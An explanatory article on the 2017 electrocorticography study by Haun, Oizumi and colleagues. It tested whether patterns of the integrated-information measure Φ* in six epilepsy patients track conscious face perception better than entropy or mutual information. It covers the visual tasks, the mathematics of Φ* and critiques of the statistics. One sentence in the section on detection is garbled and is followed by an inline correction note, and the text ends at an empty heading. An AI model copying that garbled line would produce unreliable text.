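# The 2017 electrocorticography study of integrated information and conscious perception by Haun and colleagues

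## The theory's prediction and the visual tasks used to test it

Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, recorded electrical activity from electrodes on the brains of six people with epilepsy while they looked at faces and other images, some of them barely visible. They tested whether a measure inspired by integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of what consciousness is, follows what a person sees. At some recording sites it did, and on average it sorted the patients' percepts better than entropy and mutual information, two more ordinary measures of brain signals.

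The journal eNeuro published the paper on 19 September 2017, with the peer reviews and the authors' replies beneath it. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2016) had posted an earlier version as a preprint on 15 February 2016, under the title *Contents of Consciousness Investigated as Integrated Information in Direct Human Brain Recordings*. The older title is more exact about which half of the theory the study tested, namely its account of the contents of consciousness.

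### Contents, level and the prediction

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) tried to explain why we are conscious when awake and much less so in dreamless sleep, and why some parts of the brain contribute sight to our experience while others contribute hearing. His answer to both was that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information.

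The theory starts from experience and works towards the brain. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, list five properties that they hold to be true of every conceivable experience, and the 2017 study mainly uses three. An experience is specific, in that being this one rules out an enormous number of others. It is unified, so the left and right sides of a bedroom come as one scene rather than two separate experiences. It is also composed of parts, with colours belonging to surfaces, surfaces to objects and objects to a scene.

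Tononi and his colleagues then ask what a physical system would need to have the same properties. For unity, they propose that it needs integrated information, written Φ, which is the information the whole system carries beyond what its parts carry separately. If Φ is zero, the system is only a collection of separate things. To account for the parts of an experience, one can repeat the calculation for every smaller group of elements in the system. This gives a set of values with a definite arrangement, and IIT identifies the character of an experience with a structure of this kind.

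Haun and colleagues give an invented example, which they call an enormous simplification. Suppose one population of neurons responds to eyes, another to a nose, another to a mouth, and a fourth to a group of features together. All four are active when a person sees a face, but that alone would not explain why the person sees a face and not just separate features. According to the theory, the features are bound together by how the populations integrate information with one another. The nose population might be moderately integrated with the mouth and eye populations, which are hardly integrated with each other, while all three are strongly integrated with the group population. That pattern would be the physical counterpart of seeing a face. The researchers could not assign such roles to their own electrodes, so the example illustrates the theory and is not a finding.

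Research on consciousness distinguishes its level from its contents. The level is how conscious a person is overall, for example awake or under anaesthesia. The contents are what the person is experiencing at a given moment, such as a face or a house. According to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, IIT describes the contents with a detailed structure and the level with a single total, Φ. All six patients were awake throughout the 2017 experiments, so the study concerns only contents. A patient who misses a face on a trial is still conscious but sees something else.

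Haun and colleagues reasoned that if experience and structure are identical, they must change together. They therefore predicted that recordings would show similar patterns of integrated information for percepts that are alike to the person, and different patterns for percepts that differ. Tononi and Boly still state the theory this way, saying that similarities between structures should account for similarities between experiences.

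The prediction can be tested because the percept, meaning what the person consciously sees, can differ from the stimulus on the screen. Visual cortex responds to images whether or not anyone notices them, so a pattern that merely followed the image would tell us little about experience. The experimenters therefore needed cases where the same image leads to different percepts, and cases where quite different displays lead to the same percept. They also needed to compare integrated information with other measures, namely entropy and mutual information. Most theories of consciousness would be compatible with face-sensitive cortex behaving differently when someone sees a face. IIT specifically predicts that the difference is one of integration, so the argument depends heavily on that comparison.

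### The electrodes and the patients

Electrocorticography (ECoG) records voltages from electrodes on the surface of the brain, under the skull. Surgeons place the electrodes in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, to find where their seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to do experiments while the electrodes are in place. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of human intracranial research, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) put the signal-to-noise ratio at ten to a hundred times that of scalp electrodes. The location of the signal is also far more certain, because researchers don't have to infer it from outside the head.

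Doctors decide where the electrodes go in each patient. Baroni, van Kempen and colleagues (2017), who studied five of the same six people in *Intracranial Markers of Conscious Face Perception in Humans*, confirm that clinical criteria alone determined the placement. Large areas of the brain therefore go unrecorded, and Stockart and colleagues note that the occipital and parietal lobes often get too few electrodes. Each electrode in the study by Haun and colleagues also summed the activity of many tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers give this as a reason not to call their work a direct test of IIT, since the units that matter to the theory may be much smaller.

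All six patients had a grid of electrodes over the side (lateral surface) of the temporal lobe, on the left in four patients and on the right in two. Five also had strips of electrodes on the underside (ventral surface), which includes the fusiform gyrus, a fold of cortex long associated with seeing faces. The analysis excluded the patients' frontal and deep electrodes. One reviewer pointed out that no electrode lay over primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex.

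The table sets out who did what, as Haun and colleagues report it.

| Patient | Sex, handedness | Likely seizure source | Arrays | Tasks analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | male, left | left temporal neocortex | lateral | flash suppression, backward masking |
| 153 | female, right | right anterior medial temporal lobe | lateral, ventral | all three |
| 154 | male, right | right medial temporal lobe | lateral, ventral | flash suppression, unmasked |
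| 156 | female, right | left anterior ventral cortex | lateral, ventral | backward masking |
| 168 | male, right | left anterior lateral temporal cortex | lateral, ventral | flash suppression, unmasked |
| 178 | male, right | uncertain, probably left medial temporal lobe | lateral, ventral | backward masking, unmasked |

Only Patient 153 contributed data from all three tasks, so the study can test whether the same percept produces the same pattern across all of them in only one person. The statistical analysis treats each combination of patient, task and array as a separate condition, giving 22 conditions from six patients.

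The patients had epilepsy, so the results might not hold for healthy brains. The team did not record within 48 hours of a major seizure. When a reviewer asked about the issue, they replied that every patient's seizures began away from the sites used in the main analysis, and that they had seen little abnormal activity between seizures. They had no comparable result from people without epilepsy.

### Three ways of showing a face

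The main task used continuous flash suppression (CFS), a method that Tsuchiya and Christof Koch introduced in 2005. The patient looks through mirrors that send a different picture to each eye. One eye gets a rapid series of colourful patchworks, called Mondrians after the painter, while the other gets a still image, which the flashing often keeps out of awareness.

Each trial had two intervals of 200 milliseconds, about a second apart. In both, three Mondrians flashed one after another to one eye. The other eye was shown a face in one interval and a blank grey field in the other. The face's contrast varied from trial to trial among three levels, which were 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent for some patients and 25, 50 and 100 per cent for others. The patient then chose which interval had contained the face, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly, and rated how visible the face had been on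 a four-point scale. Baroni and colleagues, describing the same task, define 1 as no face at all, 2 as a weak glimpse, 3 as a face seen almost clearly and 4 as a face seen clearly.

Haun and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as seen faces. They called the rest "visible Mondrians", since that is what the patient was presumably experiencing. A weak glimpse of a face therefore counts as not seeing one, which is debatable. The justification is that patients chose the right interval at close to chance when they gave the lower ratings. To check that each patient had understood the task and was using the scale sensibly, the team kept only sessions in which accuracy rose with both the contrast of the face and the patient's rating.

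Backward masking hides a picture by showing another one soon after it. In this task, a face appeared for a single frame, about 13 milliseconds, in one of four quadrants of the screen, with visual noise in the other three. A blank screen followed. Then, after a delay of 13 to 213 milliseconds from when the face appeared, noise filled all four quadrants for 200 milliseconds. When the delay was short, the patient often did not consciously see the face. The patient reported which quadrant the face had been in and which of three emotional expressions it wore.

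In this task, the researchers inferred whether patients had seen the target from their answers about its location and expression, without asking them directly. A trial counted as seen if both answers were right, which happens by chance once in twelve guesses, and as unseen if the location was wrong. They excluded trials with the right location but the wrong expression. This method still counts some lucky guesses as seen. If a patient saw nothing on 120 trials and guessed evenly, about 10 would count as seen, 90 would count as unseen and 20 would be excluded, so roughly one in ten of the remaining trials would be mislabeled. The team had originally designed the task to study emotion and consciousness, and reused the data because its targets were also faces.

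In the unmasked task, upright faces, upside-down faces, houses, line drawings of tools and still Mondrians appeared at the centre of the screen for 500 milliseconds each. In some blocks the patient watched for a change in the small cross at the centre, and in others for a repeat of the same category of image. The researchers required some responses but set no threshold for accuracy. They assumed that the patients had seen every image, which is hard to dispute because each one appeared unmasked for half a second where the patients were looking.

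### Keeping the image the same

One comparison among all these holds the stimulus constant. It takes only the CFS intervals that contained a face at the middle contrast, and divides them by whether the patient reported seeing it. A stronger face drives visual cortex harder and is also easier to see, so a comparison across contrasts cannot separate what the eye received from what the person experienced. At a single contrast, the difference that remains is in the report. ("Constant" refers to the contrast. Baroni and colleagues describe four different faces with two expressions in their account of the task, so there was some variety from trial to trial.)

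The other comparisons are less tightly controlled. In the broader CFS analysis, the visible Mondrian category includes intervals with no face, and the seen faces include all three contrasts. In backward masking, the timing of the mask differs systematically between trials where people see the target and trials where they do not, a weakness that Stockart and colleagues raise against the method in general. The unmasked task compares plainly different pictures. But these tasks add a test of the other half of the prediction, because the patient sees a face in very different displays: a dim face behind flashing patterns, a face shown for 13 milliseconds in one corner of the screen, and a face in plain view for half a second.

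Comparing seen and unseen trials does not isolate the conscious experience, even when the stimuli are identical. A person who happens to be paying attention at the right moment is more likely to see the face, and a person who has seen it will start to remember it and prepare an answer. Baroni and colleagues distinguish these prerequisites and consequences from the core of a conscious percept, and warn that such a comparison picks up all three. The unmasked task helps a little because patients could see the image without effort and did not have to report on its visibility.

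### Whether detecting a face amounts to seeing it

One of the two published reviews challenged the inference from behaviour to consciousness. The reviewer doubted that detection is enough to show consciousness, since an amoeba detects things in its surroundings and responds appropriately without a nervous system. Judging a facial expression is more demanding and might seem to need consciousness, but other primates can also process expressions, and whether they are conscious is harder to assess. The reviewer suggested that the paper present its measure as capturing some aspect of perception and omit the word "conscious". The journal names Phillip Alday as a reviewer but does not state which report is his.

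Haun and colleagues agreed that detecting a stimulus does not by itself show conscious perception. They cited blindsight, in which people with damage to visual cortex respond correctly to things they report not seeing. But they said they had never used detection alone as the criterion. They described continuous flash suppression (CFS) as the primary and most stringent test, because it included the patients' judgements of their own experience, and the other two tasks as secondary data that show how far the result generalises. For backward masking, they conceded that both healthy people and people with blindsight can discriminate emotions without awareness, but they knew of no case in which someone had unconsciously got both the location and the emotion right.

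For CFS this seems to me-free reading of the objection largely fails.

 

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "For CFS, the objection largely fails."]

In that task, the experimenters sorted trials by how visible the patients said the face was, which is about as close to experience as an experimenter can get. The authors' reply loosely describes the criterion as correct detection with high confidence, but the paper's methods use visibility ratings, and confidence in an answer is different from how clearly one saw a face. Baroni and colleagues defend the visibility scale as the more direct measure of conscious perception, so the published method is better than the reply suggests. The reviewer's doubt about performance applies fully to backward masking, where "seen" means only that the patient performed well.

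Haun and colleagues kept the word "conscious" in the revised text but narrowed their claim to the conscious perception of an object, which they distinguish from conscious experience as a whole.

The reviewer also asked what results the measure would give in people with blindsight. The authors answered that it would be "very bad news for our hypothesis" if high-level visual cortex still produced patterns matching stimuli that the person claimed not to see. However, IIT ties experience to one set of elements, the complex, in which integrated information reaches its maximum, and they would expect the unconscious activity to lie outside it. They had no practical way to identify the complex in a human brain, so a defender of the theory could attribute an unwelcome result from blindsight to activity outside the complex.

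## How the pattern of integrated information is computed

Nobody can calculate Φ from brain recordings, so Haun and colleagues tested the prediction with a substitute called Φ*. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues developed Φ* for recorded signals in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015). Two of them, Masafumi Oizumi and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, also worked on the 2017 study. Like Φ, Φ* is based on the idea that a whole can carry information its parts lack, but it measures that information differently.

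### Why Φ itself is out of reach

Calculating Φ requires assuming that a system is equally likely to start in any of its possible states, then working out what each state would lead to. But a recording shows only the states the brain actually entered. As Oizumi and colleagues point out, an experimenter would have to force the brain into the remaining states by stimulating some neurons and silencing the rest, which is hardly feasible.

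A further problem is that "equally likely" has a clear meaning for a switch that is either on or off, but not for a voltage, which can take any value on a continuous scale without fixed limits. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, noted that Φ, as then defined, applied only to discrete Markov systems, which have separate, countable states and a next state that depends only on the present one. Such systems are unusual in biology.

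The current version of the theory still has this difficulty, according to the 2026 review by Barrett and colleagues. At the scales researchers normally model, what happens next in the brain depends on earlier states as well as the present one. The present state therefore doesn't fix the probabilities of the next, and the formula for Φ has no unique answer. If Barrett and colleagues are right, Φ is undefined for a brain, so faster computers would not make it possible to calculate.

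Φ is also extremely demanding to compute. For the third version of the theory, which was current in 2017, the amount of computation grows as n × 53ⁿ for n on-off elements, so each added element multiplies it more than fiftyfold. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements. Haun and colleagues analysed channels in groups of four, well within that limit, so their obstacle was the kind of data they had rather than the amount of computation.

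### Entropy and mutual information

A channel in the study is the difference in voltage between two neighbouring electrodes. The state of a group of n channels at time t, written Xₜ, is the list of their n voltages. The researchers looked at windows of 200 milliseconds, which they considered a realistic timescale for conscious perception and long enough to give usable statistics. Successive windows were 100 milliseconds apart.

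For each window they calculated a covariance matrix, Σ(Xₜ), a table of how much each channel varies and how far each pair varies together. If the voltages follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), this matrix is enough to give the entropy H, which measures how uncertain the state is:

H(Xₜ) = ½ ln det Σ(Xₜ) + (n/2) ln(2πe)

The determinant, det, grows with the volume of the cloud that the states would form if plotted with one axis per channel, so a larger cloud means higher entropy. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

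The next quantity is the mutual information I between the present state and the state a time τ earlier. It measures how much knowing the earlier state reduces uncertainty about the present one. The researchers tried τ values of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 milliseconds.

I = H(Xₜ) − H(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) = ½ ln [ det Σ(Xₜ) / det Σ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) ]

Here Σ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) is the covariance that remains after using the past to predict the present:

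Σ(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) = Σ(Xₜ) − Σ(Xₜ, Xₜ₋τ) Σ(Xₜ₋τ)⁻¹ Σ(Xₜ, Xₜ₋τ)ᵀ

The matrix Σ(Xₜ, Xₜ₋τ) holds the covariances between each channel at time t and each channel at the earlier time t−τ. A single trial gives a noisy estimate of these covariances, so the researchers averaged the matrices over several trials before calculating anything from them. For the statistical analysis, they averaged three trials at a time. They also applied shrinkage, a standard correction that makes covariance estimates from little data more stable.

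The Gaussian assumption keeps the calculation short, at the price of ignoring any relation between channels that a straight line would not capture.

### Mismatched decoding

Mutual information (I) is high whenever the past of a group of channels predicts its present, even if each channel's past predicts only its own present. Integrated information should exclude this self-prediction. One of the measures that Barrett and Seth proposed does so by calculating I for each part separately and subtracting the results from I for the whole.

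Oizumi and colleagues object that this subtraction can give a negative result. If two channels are perfect copies of each other, the pair carries the same amount of information, I, as either channel alone, but the subtraction removes I twice and leaves −I. They argue that integrated information must never fall below zero or exceed the information in the whole, because otherwise one can't interpret it as the extra information that the whole provides.

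Their solution is to think of a decoder who sees the present state and tries to work out the past one. With an accurate statistical model of the group, the decoder can recover an amount of information equal to I. Now suppose the decoder wrongly believes that each part depends only on its own past and has nothing to do with the others. This is mismatched decoding, and the mismatched information I* is what the decoder can still recover. The loss is Φ*:

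Φ* = I − I*

The decoder's false model, q, simply multiplies together the probabilities for the separate parts M₁, M₂ and so on:

q(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) = p(M₁,ₜ | M₁,ₜ₋τ) × p(M₂,ₜ | M₂,ₜ₋τ) × …

The mismatched information is then

I* = max over β of the average of { β ln q(Xₜ | Xₜ₋τ) − ln ∫ p(x) q(Xₜ | x)^β dx }

The average is over pairs of past and present states, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The first term measures how well the false model fits the true past, and the second measures how well it fits possible pasts in general. The number β sets how much the decoder relies on the model. With two identical channels, a decoder that treated them as independent would count the same evidence twice. Setting β to ½ cancels the double counting exactly, so I* equals I and Φ* is zero. In general, I* lies between 0 and I, so Φ* does too.

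### Two channels worked through

For example, suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other at any one moment. In case A, each channel's present has a correlation of 0.6 with its own past and none with the other's. In case B, each channel's present has a correlation of 0.6 with the other's past and none with its own.

The covariance matrix is the same in both cases and its determinant is 1, so H = ln(2πe) = 2.84 nats. The past also predicts the present equally well in both cases. A correlation of 0.6 explains 0.36 of a channel's variance and leaves 0.64 unexplained, which gives I = ½ ln(1/0.64²) = −ln(0.64) = 0.446 nats.

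| Quantity, in nats | Case A: own past | Case B: other's past |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, H | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Mutual information, I | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Mismatched information, I* | 0.446 | 0 |
| Integrated information, Φ* | 0 | 0.446 |

In case A, the channels really are independent, so a decoder that assumes independence loses no information. In case B, each channel's present is unrelated to its own past, so the same decoder loses all the information. Entropy and mutual information are the same in both cases, but Φ* differs between them, which is why the experiment compares the three measures.

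The choice of the lag τ can greatly affect Φ*. If case B repeats at every step, then over two steps each channel's influence passes to the other channel and back. Each channel then has a correlation of 0.36 with its own past and none with the other's, so Φ* is zero at twice the original lag. Haun and colleagues chose the lag and the group of channels by looking for the largest rise in Φ* after a stimulus.

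(For Gaussian data there is a direct formula for I*. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, reported that the version Oizumi and colleagues had published was wrong, although the two teams' simulations agreed. The formula in the 2015 preprint does give the correct values for both cases here.)

### Finding the weakest link

Two channels can be divided in only one way, but four can be divided in 14: four ways to split off a single channel, three ways to make two pairs, six ways to make a pair and two single channels, and one way to separate all four. Φ* generally differs from one division to the next. IIT uses the division across which the system is least integrated, called the minimum information partition, because a system that is weakly integrated across any one division is weakly integrated as a whole.

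Simply taking the smallest Φ* would be unfair, since a small part has little information to share in the first place, and cutting a system into more pieces destroys more. Haun and colleagues therefore followed the 2008 version of the theory and divided Φ* for each partition P by a correction:

N_P = (m − 1) × (entropy of the part with the lowest entropy)

where m is the number of parts. They chose the partition with the smallest Φ*/N_P and then reported the uncorrected Φ* across it.

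Oizumi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the correction, which was designed for discrete states, suits continuous ones. Mediano and colleagues add that rescaling a continuous quantity changes its entropy. For example, a channel with a standard deviation of 50 microvolts has an entropy of 5.33 nats in microvolts but −1.58 nats in millivolts. Dividing by a negative number would favour the strongest link over the weakest. Using microvolts would avoid this, but the choice of partition can still depend on the unit. The unit does not affect Φ* across a given partition, nor does it affect results for pairs of channels, which have only one partition.

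### From single values to a pattern

Φ* is a single number for a group of channels. To get something that could correspond to the contents of an experience, Haun and colleagues calculated it for every subsystem, meaning every subset of at least two channels. Four channels A, B, C and D have 11 subsystems: the six pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the four triples ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD, and the full set ABCD. The 11 values together are the Φ*-pattern. The full set has 14 partitions, each triple has four and each pair has one, so a single pattern requires 14 + 16 + 6 = 36 calculations of I*.

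The researchers also calculated patterns of H and I for the same 11 subsystems, but these behave differently from Φ* as the subsystems grow. Adding a channel can never reduce the mutual information between a group's past and its present, but it can reduce Φ*. Suppose that A, C and D interact strongly, and that B has little to do with them. Any cut through ACD destroys a lot of information, so its Φ* is high. In ABCD, separating B from the rest destroys little information. That cut becomes the minimum information partition, and Φ* for the full set is only the small amount lost across it. Similarly, adding an unrelated third channel to case B above leaves the pair's Φ* at 0.446, but the triple has a Φ* of zero. In the study's detailed example, from Patient 153, ACD had a higher Φ* than ABCD for this reason.

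The values in a pattern are related because the subsystems overlap and contain one another. Haun and colleagues drew each pattern as a graph with 11 points, and joined two points if adding or removing one channel would turn one subsystem into the other.

Haun and colleagues interpret the smaller subsystems as corresponding to particular features of an experience, and the larger ones to the binding of those features. In their invented example of a face, the eye, nose and mouth populations together have a Φ* above zero even though the eyes and mouth are hardly integrated with each other, because any division of the three cuts at least one of the nose's links. This account of how the pattern might match an experience is coherent, but the recordings cannot confirm it while the roles of the channels are unknown.

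The calculation does not fully justify Haun and colleagues' description of Φ* as a measure of causal interactions. If an unrecorded part of the brain sends a signal that reaches one recording site a few milliseconds before another, the first site's past activity will help predict the second site's present activity. Φ* will then rise even if neither site affects the other.

### How Φ* performs in simulations

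Mediano and colleagues compared Φ* with five related measures in simulated networks. Each node's activity was a weighted sum of the nodes' previous activity plus random noise. The team varied the strength of the connections and how much noise the nodes shared. They wanted a measure that reflects both integration and segregation, meaning that the nodes influence one another without all doing the same thing.

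| Measure | What it captures | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | information lost when the parts' own information is subtracted | erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | uncertainty added by splitting the system | mostly follows shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | information available only from the parts together | reflects integration and segregation |
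| Φ* | decoding lost by ignoring links between parts | reflects integration and segregation |
| Geometric Φ | distance from the nearest model without those links | mostly follows connection strength |
| Causal density | average directed influence between nodes | reflects integration and segregation |

Φ* was one of the three best measures. In networks of two nodes, it rose as the connections grew stronger and fell to zero as shared noise made the nodes identical. In random networks of eight nodes, it was highest when the number of connections and the average correlation between nodes were moderate. These results reasonably support choosing Φ* over the simpler subtraction.

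In the simulations, no two measures agreed in every analysis, so a finding based on Φ* might not hold for another, equally valid measure of integrated information. A simple one-way ring had a higher Φ* than a small-world network, although most people would call the small-world network more complex. Shared noise reduced Φ* in the two-node network but increased it on average in the random networks. Neighbouring patches of cortex are likely to share inputs, and the simulations do not establish whether this would raise or lower Φ*.

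In their comparison, Mediano and colleagues also left out the entropy correction that Haun and colleagues used. They say the correction can make results unstable, and they avoided needing it by considering only divisions into two equal halves.

Their simulations compared the substitutes with one another, whereas Nilsen and colleagues compared them with Φ itself, in on-off networks small enough for an exact calculation. They used the third version of the theory to calculate Φ for every state of 1,981 networks of three to six nodes, then took each network's highest value. The rank correlation between these values and Φ* was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. It fell to 0.70 when the team removed networks whose highest Φ was exactly 0 or 1, many of which were simple chains or loops. A low Φ* was a fairly good sign of low Φ, but a high Φ* did not reliably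 indicate high Φ, because one cluster of networks had high Φ* and low Φ.

Nilsen and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. IIT's own calculation cuts connections in one direction at a time and gives a Φ of zero to a network in which signals only travel forwards, whereas Φ* cuts both directions at once. If channel 1's past has a correlation of 0.6 with channel 2's present, and there is no other relation between them, Φ* is 0.223 nats. Under IIT, such a pair would not be integrated. In a study of vision, signals passing forward from one visual area to the next could therefore raise Φ* without the two-way interaction that the theory requires.

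Both comparisons also treated Φ* as a single number for a whole network. Neither tested whether a Φ*-pattern resembles the structure that IIT identifies with an experience, a resemblance the 2017 study relies on. Nilsen and colleagues recommend that future measures combine values from many subsets of a system, as the Φ*-pattern already did.

### A proxy for Φ, at a coarse scale

Haun and colleagues call Φ* an approximation, but Barrett and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that this is the wrong word for any measure of integrated information so far applied to brain data. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and the difference between them has a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, since one can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is informative about a country's standard of living,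 but it is only a proxy because no formula connects the two. On this view, Φ* is also a proxy, because Φ is undefined for a brain and the error therefore can't be measured.

Oizumi and colleagues give the best available reply. They prove that Φ* equals the 2008 version of Φ, averaged over a system's states, if all past states are equally likely. The two are therefore mathematically related, and more closely than GDP and living standards are. But one cannot make that assumption about voltages, and the proof concerns a version of the theory that Tononi and his colleagues have since replaced twice. It also puts no limit on the error in a real recording, so Barrett and colleagues are right about the word.

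Because Φ* is a proxy for Φ, a supporter of IIT could reasonably blame the proxy if Φ* failed to track what people see. A match between Φ* and perception supports the theory only to the extent that Φ* and Φ correlate in cortex, which nobody has been able to check.

Haun and colleagues caution that each electrode reflects the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. This coarse spatial scale widens the gap between Φ* and Φ. According to the theory, the right units and time step are those that give the most integrated information, but Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how to search for them in a real physical system. The study instead used what the electrodes provided, four channels on the surface of the brain. The Φ*-pattern of these channels could differ greatly from one calculated among the neurons underneath, even if the theory is correct.

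## What the recordings showed and how far the analysis supports it

The clearest result comes from four channels over the right fusiform gyrus of Patient 153. In all three tasks, the Φ* values there were larger when she saw a face than when she did not, and they generally peaked at subsystem ACD. Across all six patients, Φ*-patterns also sorted percepts better than patterns of entropy or mutual information did, though the average advantage was modest and the statistics make it look more certain than it is.

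### The fusiform channels of Patient 153

Haun and colleagues first tracked the three measures over 45 trials of continuous flash suppression (CFS) in which Patient 153 gave a high-contrast face the top visibility rating. Entropy and mutual information fell a few hundred milliseconds after the face appeared, in much the same way for most of the 11 subsystems. Φ* varied more across subsystems, staying near zero for most, rising for BD and ACD, and dropping from a high starting value for BCD.

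The researchers then compared whole patterns from 200 to 400 milliseconds after onset. In the CFS task, patterns for unseen faces were smaller and tended to peak at ABC, whose Φ* hardly depended on what she saw. Patterns from intervals without a face were very similar to those for unseen faces. There were 94 seen and 95 unseen trials, but the two sets differed in more than what she perceived.

| Face contrast | Seen trials | Correct interval chosen | Unseen trials | Correct interval chosen |
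|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 55 | 6 | 5 |
| 25% | 31 | 29 | 33 | 18 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 3 | 56 | 31 |

More than half of the seen faces had the highest contrast, and more than half of the unseen ones had the lowest, so pooling the trials mostly compares high-contrast images with low-contrast ones. The fair comparison is between the 31 seen and 33 unseen trials at 25 per cent contrast. In those trials, the participant found the face almost every time when she reported seeing it, and did little better than chance when she did not.

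On seven of the 94 trials counted as seen, she chose the wrong interval, so whatever she saw clearly was presumably not the face. The criteria still count the face in the other interval as seen. These seven trials can't have changed the overall result much, but they include five of the eight seen trials at the lowest contrast.

The other tasks gave similar patterns for seen faces. In the unmasked task, Haun and colleagues compared 81 upright or inverted faces with 38 Mondrians. In backward masking, they compared 68 seen faces with 28 other trials. They describe all 28 as trials on which she got the location wrong, but their breakdown shows that 18 contained no face. The remaining ten missed faces are weak evidence of how this patch of cortex behaves when a masked face goes unseen.

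To check that the patterns did not depend on averaging many trials, the researchers calculated 364 patterns from three trials each and drew a tree diagram that grouped similar ones. Patterns for seen faces from all three tasks tended to cluster together, and the clustering looked poorer for entropy and mutual information. The researchers judged this by eye and call it "merely suggestive". The clustering is the study's only evidence that a face gives the same pattern in different tasks, because the later group analysis classified each task separately.

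### How the patterns became a score

To score each condition objectively for the group analysis, the researchers moved a window of four neighbouring channels over each electrode array and kept the group with the largest evoked Φ*. Evoked Φ* was the rise in Φ* from before the stimulus to after it, measured in whichever of the 11 subsystems rose most. They averaged the rise over all images and percepts, so they did not choose channels for how well they distinguished faces from anything else.

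Haun and colleagues then sorted the trials by stimulus and percept, put them into random groups of three, and calculated one pattern for each group. The less the values of two patterns correlated, the greater the distance between them. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, to give each pattern a position in four dimensions.

The researchers used a random 70 per cent of the patterns in each category to set the category's centre and kept the other 30 per cent for testing. As an imaginary sphere grows outwards from the centre of the seen faces, it takes in more test patterns from seen faces, which count as hits, and more from other percepts, which count as false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve of hits plotted against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the AUC over the categories and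 repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

Haun and colleagues call this classification unsupervised because it does not learn which of the 11 values to weight most. The term is loose, since the method still uses labels to group the trials and locate each group's centre. But they have a good reason for leaving out the weights. A decoder with fitted weights can show that a brain area contains information about faces, but the weights don't help explain why seeing a face feels as it does. IIT predicts that similar experiences have similar structures, so the patterns should cluster without any reweighting.

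A reviewer objected that the poorer results for entropy and mutual information might hold only for this algorithm. Haun and colleagues agreed that other methods might give different results and said they had used the simplest one they could.

The choice of correlation as the distance measure is a particular worry because it compares the shapes of two patterns and ignores their overall size. This means the larger Φ* values for seen faces in Patient 153 could not have produced a good score by themselves, which is reassuring. But it could also hide real differences in entropy. Suppose entropy is 4 nats for every pair of channels, 6 for every triple and 8 for the full set, and seeing a face reduces all of these by a quarter, to 3, 4.5 and 6. The two patterns correlate perfectly, so the distance is zero and the score does not reflect the change. This could have happened, because entropy and mutual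 information did tend to fall together across subsystems after a stimulus. Using ordinary distances as well would have made the comparison fairer to both measures.

The score also doesn't reflect which subsystems contain which. In their replies to the reviewers, Haun and colleagues acknowledge that the classification treats each pattern as a plain list of numbers and loses some of its meaning. Shuffling the 11 positions in the same way for every pattern would leave the AUC unchanged. A high score therefore supports the prediction that similar percepts have similar patterns, but not the stronger idea that the nesting of subsystems mirrors how an experience is built from parts.

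### Results across the six patients

Φ* gave the best average classification in all three tasks, using one selected group of channels for each of the 22 conditions. Haun and colleagues tested the difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups of scores with the variation within them. They first rescaled the AUCs so that 0.5 became 0 and 0.84 became 1. The type of pattern had a significant effect (F(2,425) = 15.332, p < 0.001). Φ* did better than both mutual information and entropy (p < 0.001 for each). Mutual information and entropy did not differ significantly from each other.

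The published paper gives the average AUCs only as curves and points, on a scale from 0.50 to 0.70. In the abstract of the 2016 preprint, which describes an earlier version of the analysis, Haun and colleagues put peak accuracy at about 64 per cent for integrated information, 56 per cent for mutual information and 54 per cent for entropy. If the final averages were similar, a test pattern from a seen face would be closer to the centre of its category than a pattern from another percept about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, which is far too low to identify reliably what someone sees. In the final abstract, Haun and colleagues also write that percepts clustered with integrated information "but not with" the broader measures. The preprint's figures support the weaker claim that percepts clustered less well with those measures.

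Results differed widely between patients, which the averages do not show. Patient identity (F(5,425) = 47.802) had a much stronger effect than the type of pattern. The advantage of Φ* also varied significantly between patients, but not between tasks. Haun and colleagues plausibly attribute the variation between patients to differences in electrode placement.

One reviewer was concerned about the uneven numbers of trials. The authors replied that their cross-validation should remove any bias, and that accuracy was at chance before the stimulus appeared. The pre-stimulus accuracy is a useful check, because a fault in the scoring would probably have raised it too.

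The study's best evidence that Φ*-patterns relate to perception is a group result from only the CFS intervals with a face at middle contrast, where the percept varied although the contrast stayed the same. Φ* again did better than the other measures in each of the three patients with enough trials (Patients 147, 153 and 168); a fourth, Patient 154, had too few. The strength of the image cannot easily explain this result.

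The comparison also rests on very little data. If each trial goes into only one group of three, Patient 153's 31 seen and 33 unseen trials make ten seen and eleven unseen patterns, which leaves only about three of each for the test in any one split. Patient 147 completed 96 CFS trials, half as many as Patient 153. Repeating the split 20 times makes the estimate depend less on how the data happen to be divided, but adds no trials. Haun and colleagues give no separate significance test for this comparison. Their later statement that integration correlated with the percept "on a trial-by-trial basis" slightly overstates the result, because every classified pattern combined three trials that they had already sorted by percept.

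### Whether choosing channels by Φ* favoured Φ*

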